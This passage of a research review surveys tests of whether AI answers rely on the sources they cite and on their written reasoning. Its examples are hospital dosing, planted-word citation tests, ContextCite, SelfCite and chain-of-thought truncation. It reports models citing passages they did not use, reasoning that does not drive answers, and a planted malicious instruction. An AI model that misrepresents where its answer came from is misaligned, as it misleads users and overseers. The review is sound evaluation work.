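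On five document collections, CoverSynth's evidence scored 0.70–0.97 for sufficiency, 0.68–0.99 for uniqueness and 0.49–0.67 for necessity. Necessity can be low even when the evidence is useful, because some documents can substitute for others. If the gold evidence for the patient's dose were report A and the guideline, the reader would need both, and necessity would be 1. Adding report B, which could replace A, would lower it to 1/3, since only the guideline's removal would then matter. Sharma and colleagues add that scores can also be low because some documents help a searcher find the answer but add nothing for a reader who already has it. A memo stating which edition of the guideline the hospital follows is one example.

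The scores also depend on the size of each piece of evidence. On a collection of legal documents, evidence from another generator, MiRAGE, had a sufficiency of 0.95 and a necessity of 0.24, compared with 0.80 and 0.61 for CoverSynth. MiRAGE marks whole sections and CoverSynth marks short quotations, so the tests delete different amounts of text, and Sharma and colleagues caution against comparing the scores directly. Where people had marked a single passage per question, necessity was automatically 1.

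All three scores also depend on the reader model, which may already know the answer or may misunderstand a complete passage.

### How often deployed systems' citations hold up

*Beyond fabrication* (2026) recounts a 2023 audit in which Liu and colleagues found that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences written by commercial AI search engines. Newer systems search much more, but they still often cite sources that don't support their claims.

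In medicine, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, tested seven models on 800 questions and checked about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50–90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. Whole responses fail more often than individual statements because a single unsupported statement is enough to fail a response. If each statement had a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others, only about 60% of ten-statement responses would be fully supported.

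*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested research agents, which search the web repeatedly and write a report with citations, using 14 models and 130 questions. For the commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the linked pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims. A reader who finds that a cited page is on topic therefore has little assurance that it supports the claim.

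The share of claims supported also fell as the agents searched more. Onweller and colleagues set seven limits on the number of tool calls, such as searches, and the table shows the share at four of them.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload. Part of the decline could come from their scoring, which applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. If agents that search more also write longer passages between citations, more of their sentences would be matched with a source that was not meant to support them.

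The largest recent audit, *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026), draws on 171,264 conversations that 613 people donated from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and on responses to 1,000 prompts by models from the same companies. In responses that used web search, the citation right after a claim supported it only 30–46% of the time. Other citations in the same response supported some of the remaining claims. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14–53% of claims had support only in search results that the response did not cite. At least 15–20% of claims had no support in anything the search returned. These claims also tended to be less accurate. For ChatGPT, they averaged 2.84 on a factuality scale up to 5, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the citation right after them.

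Other audits report much better results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites two benchmarks. In one, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In the other, DRACO, the best system scored 65% for citation quality on 100 tasks. In *Evaluating GPT-4 Responses on Scars or Keloids for Patient Education*, 88.2% of 3,250 references were real and 95.8% of the real ones supported the content, so about 84% of all the references were real and supported the content.

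Differences in method explain some of this range. The study of scars counted references, so a statement with no reference could not lower the score. Audits also treat partial support differently. *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* has a separate grade for sources that support only part of a claim or cover only its broader topic. Onweller and colleagues instead scored a claim as unsupported if the source contradicted it, omitted it or left it uncertain. A "citation accuracy" figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the audit counted.

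Even a source that fully supports an answer may not be enough for a medical decision. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for what the user plans to do. A guideline for adults might fully support a sentence about dosing and still be the wrong source for choosing a child's dose.

### Errors by automatic judges

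Most of these audits use a language model to judge whether a source supports a claim. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2024), an earlier version of the medical audit, the model agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time. Amani and colleagues found 93% agreement with human annotators. ALCE's older model agreed with people on 85.1% of recall decisions and 77.6% of precision decisions.

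Errors at these rates can change the results considerably. Suppose sources support 80% of a system's claims, and the judge is right 90% of the time whether or not a claim is supported. It will accept 72% of all claims correctly and another 2% by mistake, so the audit will report 74%. Nearly a third of the 26% it rejects will be supported. The audit would report 86% for a system with 95% support, so it would also understate the difference between the two systems.

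The judges' errors may also differ between systems. To protect donors' privacy, Amani and colleagues used a model from each company to judge that company's conversations, so some of the differences between assistants could come from the judges. Onweller and colleagues calibrated their judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, while GPT-5.4 alone produced more than 2,000 links to check. Their relevance check also cut each source to 5,000 characters, which would leave out a dosing table near the end of a long guideline.

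### Support that depends on leaving something out

An answer can also pass every citation check because contrary evidence is missing. Suppose the record contains a newer lab report showing that the patient's kidneys have recovered. If the assistant cites only report A and the guideline, a judge may find that they support the lower dose, which would make citation recall and precision both 1. A pharmacist who also saw the newer report would reject the recommendation. Cited passages can stop supporting an answer when the reader learns more, whereas a sufficient reason in formal logic still guarantees the prediction when more features are fixed.

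Joren and colleagues' definition offers some protection, because it treats contradictory context as insufficient. But it applies to everything the model received, and readers usually see only the citations. In the donated conversations, assistants cited between 1.8% (Grok) and 34.1% (DeepSeek) of the pages their searches returned. Many of the uncited pages were probably repetitive or irrelevant, but readers can't tell whether any contradicted the answer.

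Automatic detectors have had little testing on conflicting passages. None of RINSE's three scores measures conflict. SURE-RAG does measure it, but removing that measure barely changed macro-F1, which was 0.895 with it and 0.896 without it. This is unsurprising because Qiu and colleagues created their refuted examples by changing the answer and keeping the original passages, rather than by adding passages that contradict one another.

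The selection can also start with the search. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) presented claims to assistants as either a fact-checker or a believer would, and checked whether the sources behind each statement were credible. A believer's wording could lead an assistant to search for confirmation, and its answer could then be faithful to a one-sided set of pages. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) describes DeepTRACE, a study in which research agents often gave one-sided and overconfident answers to debate questions. Their citation accuracy was only 40–80%, but better citations would not have made the answers more balanced.

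A tester can look for omitted evidence by repeating the support check with all the retrieved passages instead of only the cited ones. That would reveal the newer lab report if the assistant's search had retrieved it. Otherwise, someone would have to search the patient's record for signs that the kidneys had recovered.

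## Did the model use the passages it cites?

In the hospital case, the assistant might recommend the lower dose from memory and then cite guideline G because it supports that dose. The citation would pass every support check, so we need a different kind of test to find out whether the assistant used the guideline.

This citation would lack what Wallat and colleagues call *citation faithfulness*. A citation is faithful only if the model received the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement.

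A citation is *post-rationalized* when the model answers from its training and then finds a document to cite. Wallat and colleagues suggest that the model may find a document that seems to fit simply by matching words, so the citation can also be wrong. For example, a model might answer from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cite a document that only praises Berlin's nightlife.

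Some systems write the whole answer first and then search for documents to attach to it, so the citations cannot reflect how the model produced the answer. Other systems write the citations as part of the answer, and these may be faithful but are not guaranteed to be.

Causal influence is hard to observe, so Wallat and colleagues suggest checking two of its consequences. The first is that the model should change its statement or turn to other evidence if a tester alters the relevant information in a cited document. The second, which their experiment tested, is that the citations should stay the same if the tester adds irrelevant material and the answer doesn't change.

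### Planting words in another passage

They used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained for retrieval-augmented generation. It answered real search questions from five Wikipedia passages. The test has three steps:

1. The model answers the question and cites its sources.
2. The tester copies a cited phrase from the answer, usually two to four tokens long, and adds it to the end of a passage that the model did not cite for that phrase.
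3. The model answers again, and the tester checks whether it now cites the altered passage for the phrase.

The words "Emperor penguin" at the end of an unrelated text are not evidence of anything, so a model that cites by meaning should ignore them. Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when that passage was a random document. The rate was 57% for passages the model had considered relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else. These rates include only answers that repeated the original phrase, which made up 63–70% of all answers.

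The 57% figure describes one model from 2024 in a test designed to mislead it, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary citations are post-rationalized. Wallat and colleagues call their experiment limited and ask for tests of more models, with better controls.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026) added such a control in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model, and planted four consecutive words from its answer in another passage. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still available.

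The control repeats each run without the planted words. Subtracting the control's citation rate from the rate in the runs with planted words gives the part of that rate that the planted words caused.

| Dataset | Planted in an uncited passage from the same search | Planted in a passage from another question |
|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 10.8% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 4.4% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 7.6% |
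| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 2.1% |

The control rate for uncited passages from the same search is zero almost by definition. Removing the planted words restores the original input, and the model then repeats its original answer, which did not cite that passage for the claim. The control rate for passages from another question was 0.2%.

The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Khan and Bhuyan selected these passages because the model had cited them, so when any citation counts, the model cited them in 100% of the control runs and 79–90% of the planted runs. Without the control, the planted rate could be mistaken for widespread post-rationalization. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the matching sentence, the planted words accounted for 11–20 percentage points of the citation rate.

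Part of the gap between 57% and 14% comes from scoring, because Khan and Bhuyan counted every answer, including those that did not repeat the phrase. Excluding those answers would raise the 14% to about 23% at most. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in the models, phrases and passages. The control does not explain the gap, since it is zero for uncited passages.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct final answers. Two agents, Search-R1 and ReSearch, followed planted words about as often as the original model. The third, R-Search, did so slightly more often on all four datasets, but the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth (5.9% compared with 2.9%). The samples were large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points,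 so they could have missed a smaller improvement. The agents also had to work from five fixed passages, although they were trained to run their own searches.

This result is unsurprising because an agent that finds the right answer but cites the wrong passage still earns the full reward. Khan and Bhuyan suggest penalizing the agent during training whenever a citation follows planted words.

### What a moved citation shows

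In the Batman example, the citation changed but the answer stayed the same. The model may have taken Ledger's name from the article both times, or it may have already known the name. The planting test cannot distinguish these possibilities because it never removes the article or changes its content. It measures whether matching words can lead the model to cite a passage, but it does not measure whether any passage was necessary for the answer.

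An assistant can therefore fail the test even if it used the right passages, or pass without using them. Suppose a tester copies "poor kidney function" into the parking letter, and the assistant then cites the letter. The citation is wrong, but the recommendation may still have depended on the lab reports. Another assistant might ignore the planted words and keep citing the guideline, even though it recommended the dose from memory.

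Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that some citations may have moved because the model followed its instructions clumsily. Their prompt told it to answer only from the passages, and after planting, the altered passage does contain words from the claim. They did not check by hand how often this was the reason.

Research on models' internals gives some reason to think that citing and answering can be separate processes. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with simple questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" They ran each question once with a document containing the answer and once with an unrelated document. Just after the model wrote the answer, they measured how strongly it favoured an opening bracket, which would start a citation, over a full stop. They then used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run into the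 other, to find which parts of the model changed this preference.

Many parts of the model's computation contributed to its decision to cite. Early on, the model detected that the name in the question, "Uganda", also appeared in the document, and this signal influenced the later decision. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the most decisive parts. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the decision to cite relies heavily on matching names and may happen in parallel with producing the answer.

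Van Dort and Heuss could also adjust citing separately from answering. Amplifying the parts they had found restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly changed the answers. A developer could therefore make a model cite more without making it rely more on its documents. However, the detailed analysis covers one model with one document at a time. They also did not trace how the model produces its answers, so they could not measure how much citing and answering overlap.

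*Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (2026) reports a similar gap in two models fine-tuned to cite sources in conversation. According to the paper, the models learned to insert citation markers in suitable places, but their claims did not really depend on the cited source.

### Removing sources at random

To find out whether a passage affected the answer, a tester has to change the passages and see how the answer responds. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, do this without using the model's own citations. Their method, ContextCite, scores each source by its effect on a chosen statement:

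1. Split the documents into sources, usually sentences.
2. Remove each source with a probability of one half, and calculate the probability p that the model gives to its original statement. Repeat this, for example 32 times.
3. Convert each p to log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value, unlike a probability.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts this number from which sources were present. The fitting method, LASSO, penalizes large weights, so most sources end up with a weight of zero.
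5. Use each source's weight as its score.

With 32 removals, ContextCite takes about 32 times as much compute as writing the answer. The runs can be done in parallel and reused to score every statement in the answer. Leave-one-out would need 98 runs for one of the paper's examples, which had 98 sentences. ContextCite can use fewer because the number of removals it needs depends mainly on how many sources affect the statement, often only a handful.

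In tests on three datasets, removing the sources that ContextCite ranked highest generally lowered the statement's probability at least as much as removing those chosen by other methods. When the researchers hid a malicious instruction in the documents and the model followed it, ContextCite ranked that instruction first more than 95% of the time.

Redundant sources are harder for a linear model to handle. Fitted to all eight rows of the hospital table without the penalty, the model gives the guideline a weight of 3.0 and each lab report 1.3. This improves on leave-one-out, which gives each report zero. But a linear model assumes that the effects of removing sources add up, so it predicts that removing both reports would leave the probability of "lower the dose" at 0.64, and the assistant would still recommend it. The actual probability is 0.20.

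More copies make this worse. If five lab reports showed the same kidney problem, any one of them would matter only when the random removal took out the other four. That happens in one of every 16 removals on average, or about twice in 32. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest setting aside a few removals to check whether the linear model predicts them correctly.

ContextCite can also give a low score to a passage that fully supports the statement, if the model already learned the fact in training. It can also miss a passage's influence when that influence comes through an earlier sentence of the response. Suppose the assistant writes "The patient's kidneys are working poorly. The dose should be lower." When ContextCite scores the second sentence, the first stays in the input, so removing the lab reports doesn't remove the information about the kidneys.

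### Rewarding both properties

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, used removal tests to improve a model's citations. Let r be a statement, C all the text the model received, E the sentences it cited, and C \ E the text without those sentences. They calculate two scores:

- probability drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C \ E), which measures necessity;
- probability hold = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C), which measures sufficiency.

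The reward is their sum. The terms for the full text cancel, which leaves:

reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C \ E)

A citation gets a high reward if the statement is likely given only the cited sentences and unlikely without them. The scores below for the hospital case use natural logarithms.

| Cited documents | Probability drop | Probability hold | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and G | 1.22 | 0 | 1.22 |
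| A and B | 1.56 | −1.15 | 0.41 |
| G | 1.15 | −1.56 | −0.41 |
| A, B and G | 1.85 | 0 | 1.85 |

The guideline is necessary, but citing it alone earns a negative reward because the assistant also needs a lab report. Citing the whole record earns the highest reward. To stop the model from citing everything, Chuang and colleagues excluded citations longer than 384 tokens unless they were a single sentence.

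The researchers started with LongCite-8B, a model that others had trained to cite individual sentences. For each statement, the model generated ten sets of citations, and the researchers kept the set with the highest reward without changing the statement. They also used about 2,000 examples to train the model to prefer the selected citations over its original ones. Average citation F1, which combines citation recall and precision, rose from 73.8 to 77.5 with selection alone, 77.9 with training alone, and 79.1 with both.

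On one of the five datasets, HotpotQA, they compared different ways of selecting the citations.

| How they selected citations | Citation F1 on HotpotQA |
|---|---|
| No selection | 64.1 |
| Longest citation | 65.1 |
| Probability drop (necessity) | 66.6 |
| Probability hold (sufficiency) | 67.0 |
| Both | 68.8 |

Necessity and sufficiency each helped alone, and combining them helped more. The difference between the two is too small to show that either works better, especially on a single dataset. Citation length explains little of the gain, since choosing the longest citation added only one point.

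However, in this benchmark GPT-4o judges whether the cited sentences support each statement, not whether the model used them. The improvement therefore shows that sentences the model depends on also tend to support its statements. It cannot show that the citations became more faithful, because a post-rationalized citation, to a supporting sentence the model didn't use, would also get full marks.

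With 256 removals and a similar model, ContextCite's average F1 on the benchmark was 68.9, below LongCite-8B's 73.8. Chuang and colleagues say SelfCite outperforms ContextCite because ContextCite estimates every sentence's importance from scratch, while SelfCite only chooses among citations the model has already proposed. But ContextCite may also lose points when it correctly identifies a sentence that influenced the model but doesn't support the model's statement.

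### Influential passages without a citation

Even if every citation is correct, uncited passages may have influenced the answer. In one example from *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) gave a model ten documents and the question "Were Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood of the same nationality?" The model correctly answered that both film directors were American, and cited exactly the two documents that the benchmark lists as evidence. Faizan and Alharthi then removed one document at a time and had the model answer again. They classified seven of the eight uncited documents as influential, and one of the two cited documents as only weakly influential.

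The example shows why a perfect citation score does not show which documents affected the output, but the details are less reliable. Without access to token probabilities, the system scores influence by how much the answer's wording changes (80% of the weight) and how much the citations change (20%). An answer can therefore count as different even if it still says that both men were American. The cutoff for "influential" is normally the median score among the ten documents, so at least half pass however small their effects are.

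In this case the effects were all large. The average score was 0.97 out of 1, so even the lowest of the ten must have been about 0.65 or more. Removing the "weak" cited document must therefore also have changed the answer's wording considerably. A fairer reading is that this small, 3-billion-parameter model rewrote its answer whenever anything was missing. Faizan and Alharthi did not run the removal test on all 7,405 questions because of the cost, so they cannot say how common such cases are.

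### When the model already knows the answer

Parametric knowledge acts like an extra copy of a passage that the tester cannot remove. If the model can state a fact from memory, deleting a passage that contains it will barely change the answer. Every passage can then look unnecessary, even if the model did read the fact in one of them.

Redundant passages have the same effect, but testing the model without any documents can distinguish the two causes. Suppose a doctor asks at what level of kidney function to lower this drug's dose. The record contains the guideline and a textbook page that repeats the rule. The table shows the probability of the correct answer for two invented assistants, only one of which learned the rule in training.

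| Documents in the input | Did not learn the rule | Learned the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline and textbook page | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Textbook page only | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Guideline only | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.93 |

Leave-one-out scores both documents zero for both assistants. Removing both documents together shows that the first assistant needs at least one of them and the second needs neither.

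A tester who skips this step can wrongly conclude that the model already knew something when the passages were only redundant. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a rule based on leave-one-out. Each passage's share is the drop in log-probability from removing it, divided by the sum of the drops for all passages. With k passages, those with a share of at least 1/k count as support from the documents, and the rest are labeled as covered mainly by the model's own knowledge. In the hospital case, the guideline has the entire share and the two redundant lab reports have none. The rule would therefore label the lab results as something the assistant already knew, but it could not have learned about this patient's kidneys in training. Removing all the documents gives a probability of 0.15, which shows that the assistant needed them.

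The test without documents shows whether a model could have answered from memory, but not whether it relied on memory when it had the documents. Abbas and colleagues found that the two often differ. They changed a fact, usually a date, in every retrieved passage that contained it, so the model could not get the original value from another passage. Then they asked the question again. A model that repeats the original value is relying on memory, while one that gives the new value is following the passages.

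For 425 claims, the researchers could compare this result with Qwen2.5-7B's answers without documents. The model could state 220 of the values from memory, but it followed the altered passages for 191 of these and kept the original value for 29 (13.2%). Of the 205 values it could not state from memory, it kept the original for only 2.9%.

By this test, six open models drew 1.2% to 15.7% of their claims from memory, depending on the model. Within the Qwen family, the share rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest. In the four models that cited consistently, 89–100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation, about the same rate as other claims.

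These percentages depend on how the tester alters the passages. Abbas and colleagues at first forgot to change the titles, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" could give a different year in its text. A model that read the year from the title then seemed to be using its memory. When they also changed the titles, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 18.7% to 8.2%. The size of the change matters too. The same model kept its original answer for 4.6% of claims when the new date was two to five years off and for 16.3% when it was more than a century off, though rejecting an absurd date may be good judgement.

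Abbas and colleagues then checked whether other measures could identify which claims the model made from memory. They scored each measure by how often it ranked a claim from memory above one from the passages, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Measure | Average score over six models |
|---|---|
| Whether a passage supports the claim | 0.51 |
| Necessity (probability drop) | 0.59 |
| Sufficiency (probability hold) | 0.67 |
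| Change in certainty about the exact value when the documents are added | 0.79 |

ContextCite scored 0.51, but it was tested only on Qwen2.5-7B. The support checker failed even though the altered passages contradicted the claims the model made from memory, so it was also poor at detecting a wrong date. In ordinary use, there would be no such contradiction to detect.

Abbas and colleagues say removal gave weak results because deleting a passage takes away support for every possible answer at once. Replacing a value instead sets the passage against what the model learned in training. The best measure in the table mainly detects whether a model could state the claim without documents. On Qwen2.5-7B, its score fell from 0.78 to 0.65 among claims that the model could state without them, which is where the tester most needs help. If a system used this measure to flag doubtful citations, more than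 half of the flags would be wrong.

The hospital can run the replacement test itself by changing the dose in the guideline and in every other document that repeats it. If the assistant still recommends the old dose and cites the altered guideline, it is relying on memory, and it could make the same mistake when the hospital actually revises the guideline. If it recommends the new dose, the guideline can override its memory. But this doesn't show whether the original recommendation came from the guideline or from memory, because both gave the same dose.

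## Does the model's answer depend on its written reasoning?

The hospital's assistant may also write out its reasoning before it recommends a dose. Suppose it writes four steps:

1. Lab report A shows poor kidney function.
2. Lab report B shows the same.
3. The guideline lowers the dose of this drug when the kidneys work poorly.
4. So the dose should be lower.

Both tests also apply to written reasoning. The tester can check necessity by removing or altering some of the reasoning, and sufficiency by giving the assistant only the reasoning or a single step of it.

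The results are harder to interpret than those for documents. The question usually stays in the input, so the model can work out the answer again. The model also wrote the steps in order, so an early step can affect the answer by shaping a later one, and removing step 1 from the finished text doesn't undo its influence on step 4.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced truncation and error-insertion tests for written reasoning. They tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In the truncation test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer. In the error-insertion test, a second model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the first model continued reasoning from there.

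In one problem, 30% of people own a TV and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% own at least four. When the altered sentence gave 20% instead of 24%, the reasoning led to 6%. That was not one of the options, and the model chose 4.67%.

The reasoning affected answers far more on some tasks than others. It changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. Reasoning could also affect answers without making them much more accurate. On a set of logic questions, accuracy rose only from 42% to 43% with reasoning, yet the answers depended on the reasoning more than they did on any other set except algebra.

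Lanham and colleagues also checked whether the model benefited from something other than the content of its reasoning. Replacing the text with rows of dots did not improve accuracy over having no reasoning, so extra computing time alone did not help. Paraphrasing the reasoning left accuracy about the same, so the exact wording probably did not carry hidden information. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a simpler version of the dots check as a necessity test. It replaces the whole chain with a single "..." and counts the reasoning as faithful if the answer changes.

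### Testing one sentence at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested individual sentences in the reasoning of 16 models. Their six tasks were classifying film reviews as positive or negative, solving school maths problems, sorting news by topic, and answering medical, common-sense and science questions. Only four of the models completed all six. The method needs nothing but the models' answers, so it also works on closed commercial models. It has three parts:

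- *necessity* is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer;
- *sufficiency* is the share of sentences that produce the same answer when the model gets only that sentence of the reasoning;
- the overall score is necessity × (1 − sufficiency).

For example, if removing two of six sentences changes the answer and one sentence alone reproduces it, the score is 0.33 × 0.83, or 0.28. The results varied widely between models.

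| Model and task | Necessity | Sufficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, film reviews | 88.3% | 1.6% | 0.869 |
| GPT-5.4, film reviews | 0.1% | 98.2% | 0.000 |
| MiniMax-M2.5, film reviews | 37.1% | 60.7% | 0.146 |
| Kimi-K2.5, maths | 1.4% | 90.9% | 0.001 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, medical questions | 1.7% | 88.9% | 0.002 |

Claude Opus 4.6 answered 93.4% of the 486 medical questions correctly and wrote roughly six reasoning steps for each. Removing a step changed the answer less than 2% of the time, so a doctor who assumes that each clinical finding in those steps contributed to the diagnosis may be mistaken.

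Basu and Chakraborty then compared each model's accuracy with and without written reasoning, and sorted the results into three modes:

- In *genuine reasoning*, writing the steps raises accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, and more than 20% of the steps are necessary.
- In *scaffolding*, accuracy rises by as much but few steps are necessary. Kimi-K2.5 solved 96% of the maths problems with reasoning and 2% without it.
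- In *decoration*, accuracy rises little or not at all, and few steps are necessary.

They found no case where the steps were necessary but reasoning did not raise accuracy much, and they took this as support for their scheme. Lanham and colleagues' logic questions come close to such a case.

### Redundant or unused?

A model may have used its reasoning even when single-step necessity is low, so the label "decoration" can be misleading. Suppose the hospital's assistant sees only the question and its four steps, without the patient's record. Removing either step 1 or step 2 doesn't change the answer, because the other step reports the same problem. Removing step 3 doesn't change it either, because step 4 still gives the answer. If step 4 is removed, the assistant can work the answer out again from the remaining steps. Necessity is zero, so the score is zero, even if the assistant relied on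 every step as it wrote.

If the tester deletes step 4 before she starts, removing the guideline step changes the recommendation, and no remaining step is sufficient alone, so the score rises to 0.33. The assistant's reasoning about the patient is the same in both cases. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) deals with this problem by identifying steps that are sufficient alone and treating them as shortcuts, since any group of steps containing one would look sufficient.

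Basu and Chakraborty's score also treats sufficiency in the opposite way to ERASER, where a rationale is good if it is enough for the answer. Their score penalizes reasoning in which one sentence is enough by itself, because the other sentences then seem to add nothing. That makes sense for a calculation in which each step needs the one before, but less sense for a diagnosis, where several findings may each point to the same disease.

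The sufficiency test is also weak because the prompt still includes the question. For film reviews, the prompt contained one sentence of reasoning and the full review. DeepSeek-V3.2 classified reviews about as accurately without reasoning as with it, so its sufficiency of 96.7% may show only that it could classify a review from the review's own text.

Redundancy could explain the lowest scores, although Basu and Chakraborty argue that it cannot. If a model has two complete routes to its answer, necessity can fall to zero, because whichever route the tester breaks, the other still leads to the answer. Basu and Chakraborty reason that if a model has *k* independent routes, removing one step can disrupt at most one of them, so necessity is at most 1/*k*. They conclude that GPT-5.4's 0.1% on film reviews would imply at least 1,000 routes, which they consider absurd. But their inequality sets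 1,000 as the maximum number of routes, not the minimum.

One of their own experiments fits redundancy well, because steps became more necessary when they no longer all supported the same answer. They wrote short reviews in which either a single cue settled the answer or the cues conflicted, as in "terrible acting but beautiful story". Necessity rose from 3% with a single cue to 35% with conflicting cues for Claude Opus, and from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

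The highest scores also need checking. When o4-mini was given a whole review and one sentence of its own reasoning, it repeated its original answer only 1.6% of the time. Guessing between "positive" and "negative" would have matched about half the time. Just shuffling the sentences changed 91% of its answers. A capable model is unlikely to have reversed its answers on nearly every review, so many of the replies may have contained no answer that the scoring program could read. The program had caused a similar problem before, when an early version put the necessity of Claude's steps on news topics at 73%. The corrected version put it at 3.5%.

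Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured redundancy more directly in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, using four reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. For each of 1,880 correct solutions to maths problems, they looked for the shortest opening part after which the model still answered correctly when forced to stop reasoning. On average, the models did not need the last 61% to 93% of their steps, depending on the model and the problem set. In six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, the first step was enough for at least half of the solutions.

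This could mean either that later steps repeated the first or that the model never needed any of them. The shortest opening that Zhai and colleagues counted was one step, so a model that could answer from the question alone would produce the same result. They therefore also gave the openings to GPT-4o mini, which does not write long reasoning itself. The dispensable share fell to between 31% and 60%. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, it fell from about 91% to about 32%, so GPT-4o mini needed much of the reasoning that Qwen3-30B-Thinking could do without.

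### Reasoning that determines the answer

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) distinguish between what a reader can learn from the reasoning and what the reasoning does in the model. They call the prompt P, the chain of thought C and the answer A.

- Reasoning is *sufficient* if the entropy H(A | C) is low, meaning that someone who knows the reasoning has little uncertainty about the answer.
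- It is *necessary* if A depends causally on C, so that disturbing the reasoning changes the answer.

They add a third property, completeness, which concerns influences that the reasoning leaves out.

To measure sufficiency, they give the reasoning to a separate reference model without the prompt. Suppose this model reads the assistant's first three steps and gives "lower the dose" a probability of 0.95 and "usual dose" 0.05. The entropy is then about 0.29 bits. If the assistant had written only "I have considered the record carefully", the reference model might give each answer 0.5, and the entropy would be 1 bit. Entropy can be low even when the reasoning doesn't support the answer. For example, "The letter mentions parking, so the dose should be lower" makes the answer clear but gives no good reason for it.

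Sufficiency and necessity are independent because sufficiency depends on what the text says and necessity depends on how the model produced its answer. An assistant that always suggests the lower dose of this drug could write all four steps. The steps would be sufficient but not necessary, because the assistant would suggest the same dose without them. Another assistant might write only "Check the kidneys first". If writing this made it look at the lab reports instead of the patient's weight, the sentence would be necessary but not sufficient, because nobody could infer the dose from it.

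Jia and colleagues measured necessity in two ways. One blocks the model from reading its reasoning when it answers, and calculates how far the probabilities of the possible answers move:

D(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if blocking the reasoning makes no difference. If blocking the reasoning lowered the probability of "lower the dose" from 0.95 to 0.30, the divergence would be about 0.96, using natural logarithms. The other measure uses the gradient method to score how sensitive the answer is to each token, then calculates the reasoning's share of the total.

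To validate these measures, Jia and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B on difficult science questions, using only cases where adding a hint had changed the model's answer. Four frontier models judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of Qwen's cases and 54.3% of DeepSeek's, so they expected a good measure to give Qwen's reasoning a higher faithfulness score. The entropy and gradient measures did, but the blocking measure gave DeepSeek's reasoning the higher score, and the difference was statistically significant.

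They concluded that the blocking measure is unreliable by itself, which may be right, but the test doesn't prove it. Acknowledging a hint is mainly a matter of completeness, and by their definitions a model can acknowledge one without needing its reasoning. Qwen could have taken its answer from the hint in the prompt and said so. Blocking the reasoning would then have little effect, which would be the correct result for a measure of necessity. The test also ranked only two models, so any measure had an even chance of getting the order right by luck.

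Jia and colleagues also found that training can change how much an answer depends on the reasoning. They trained a small model on arithmetic problems with a hint that was right 75% of the time, then altered the hint either in the prompt or in the model's reasoning. As ordinary training went on, altering the hint in the prompt affected the answer more than altering it in the reasoning. Three modified training methods, including one that lets only the reasoning tokens directly shape the model's updates, largely prevented this shift. Instructions seem to have less effect. When Basu and Chakraborty told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary, necessity was 15.4%, compared with 14.1% under the standard prompt.

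### Harder tasks

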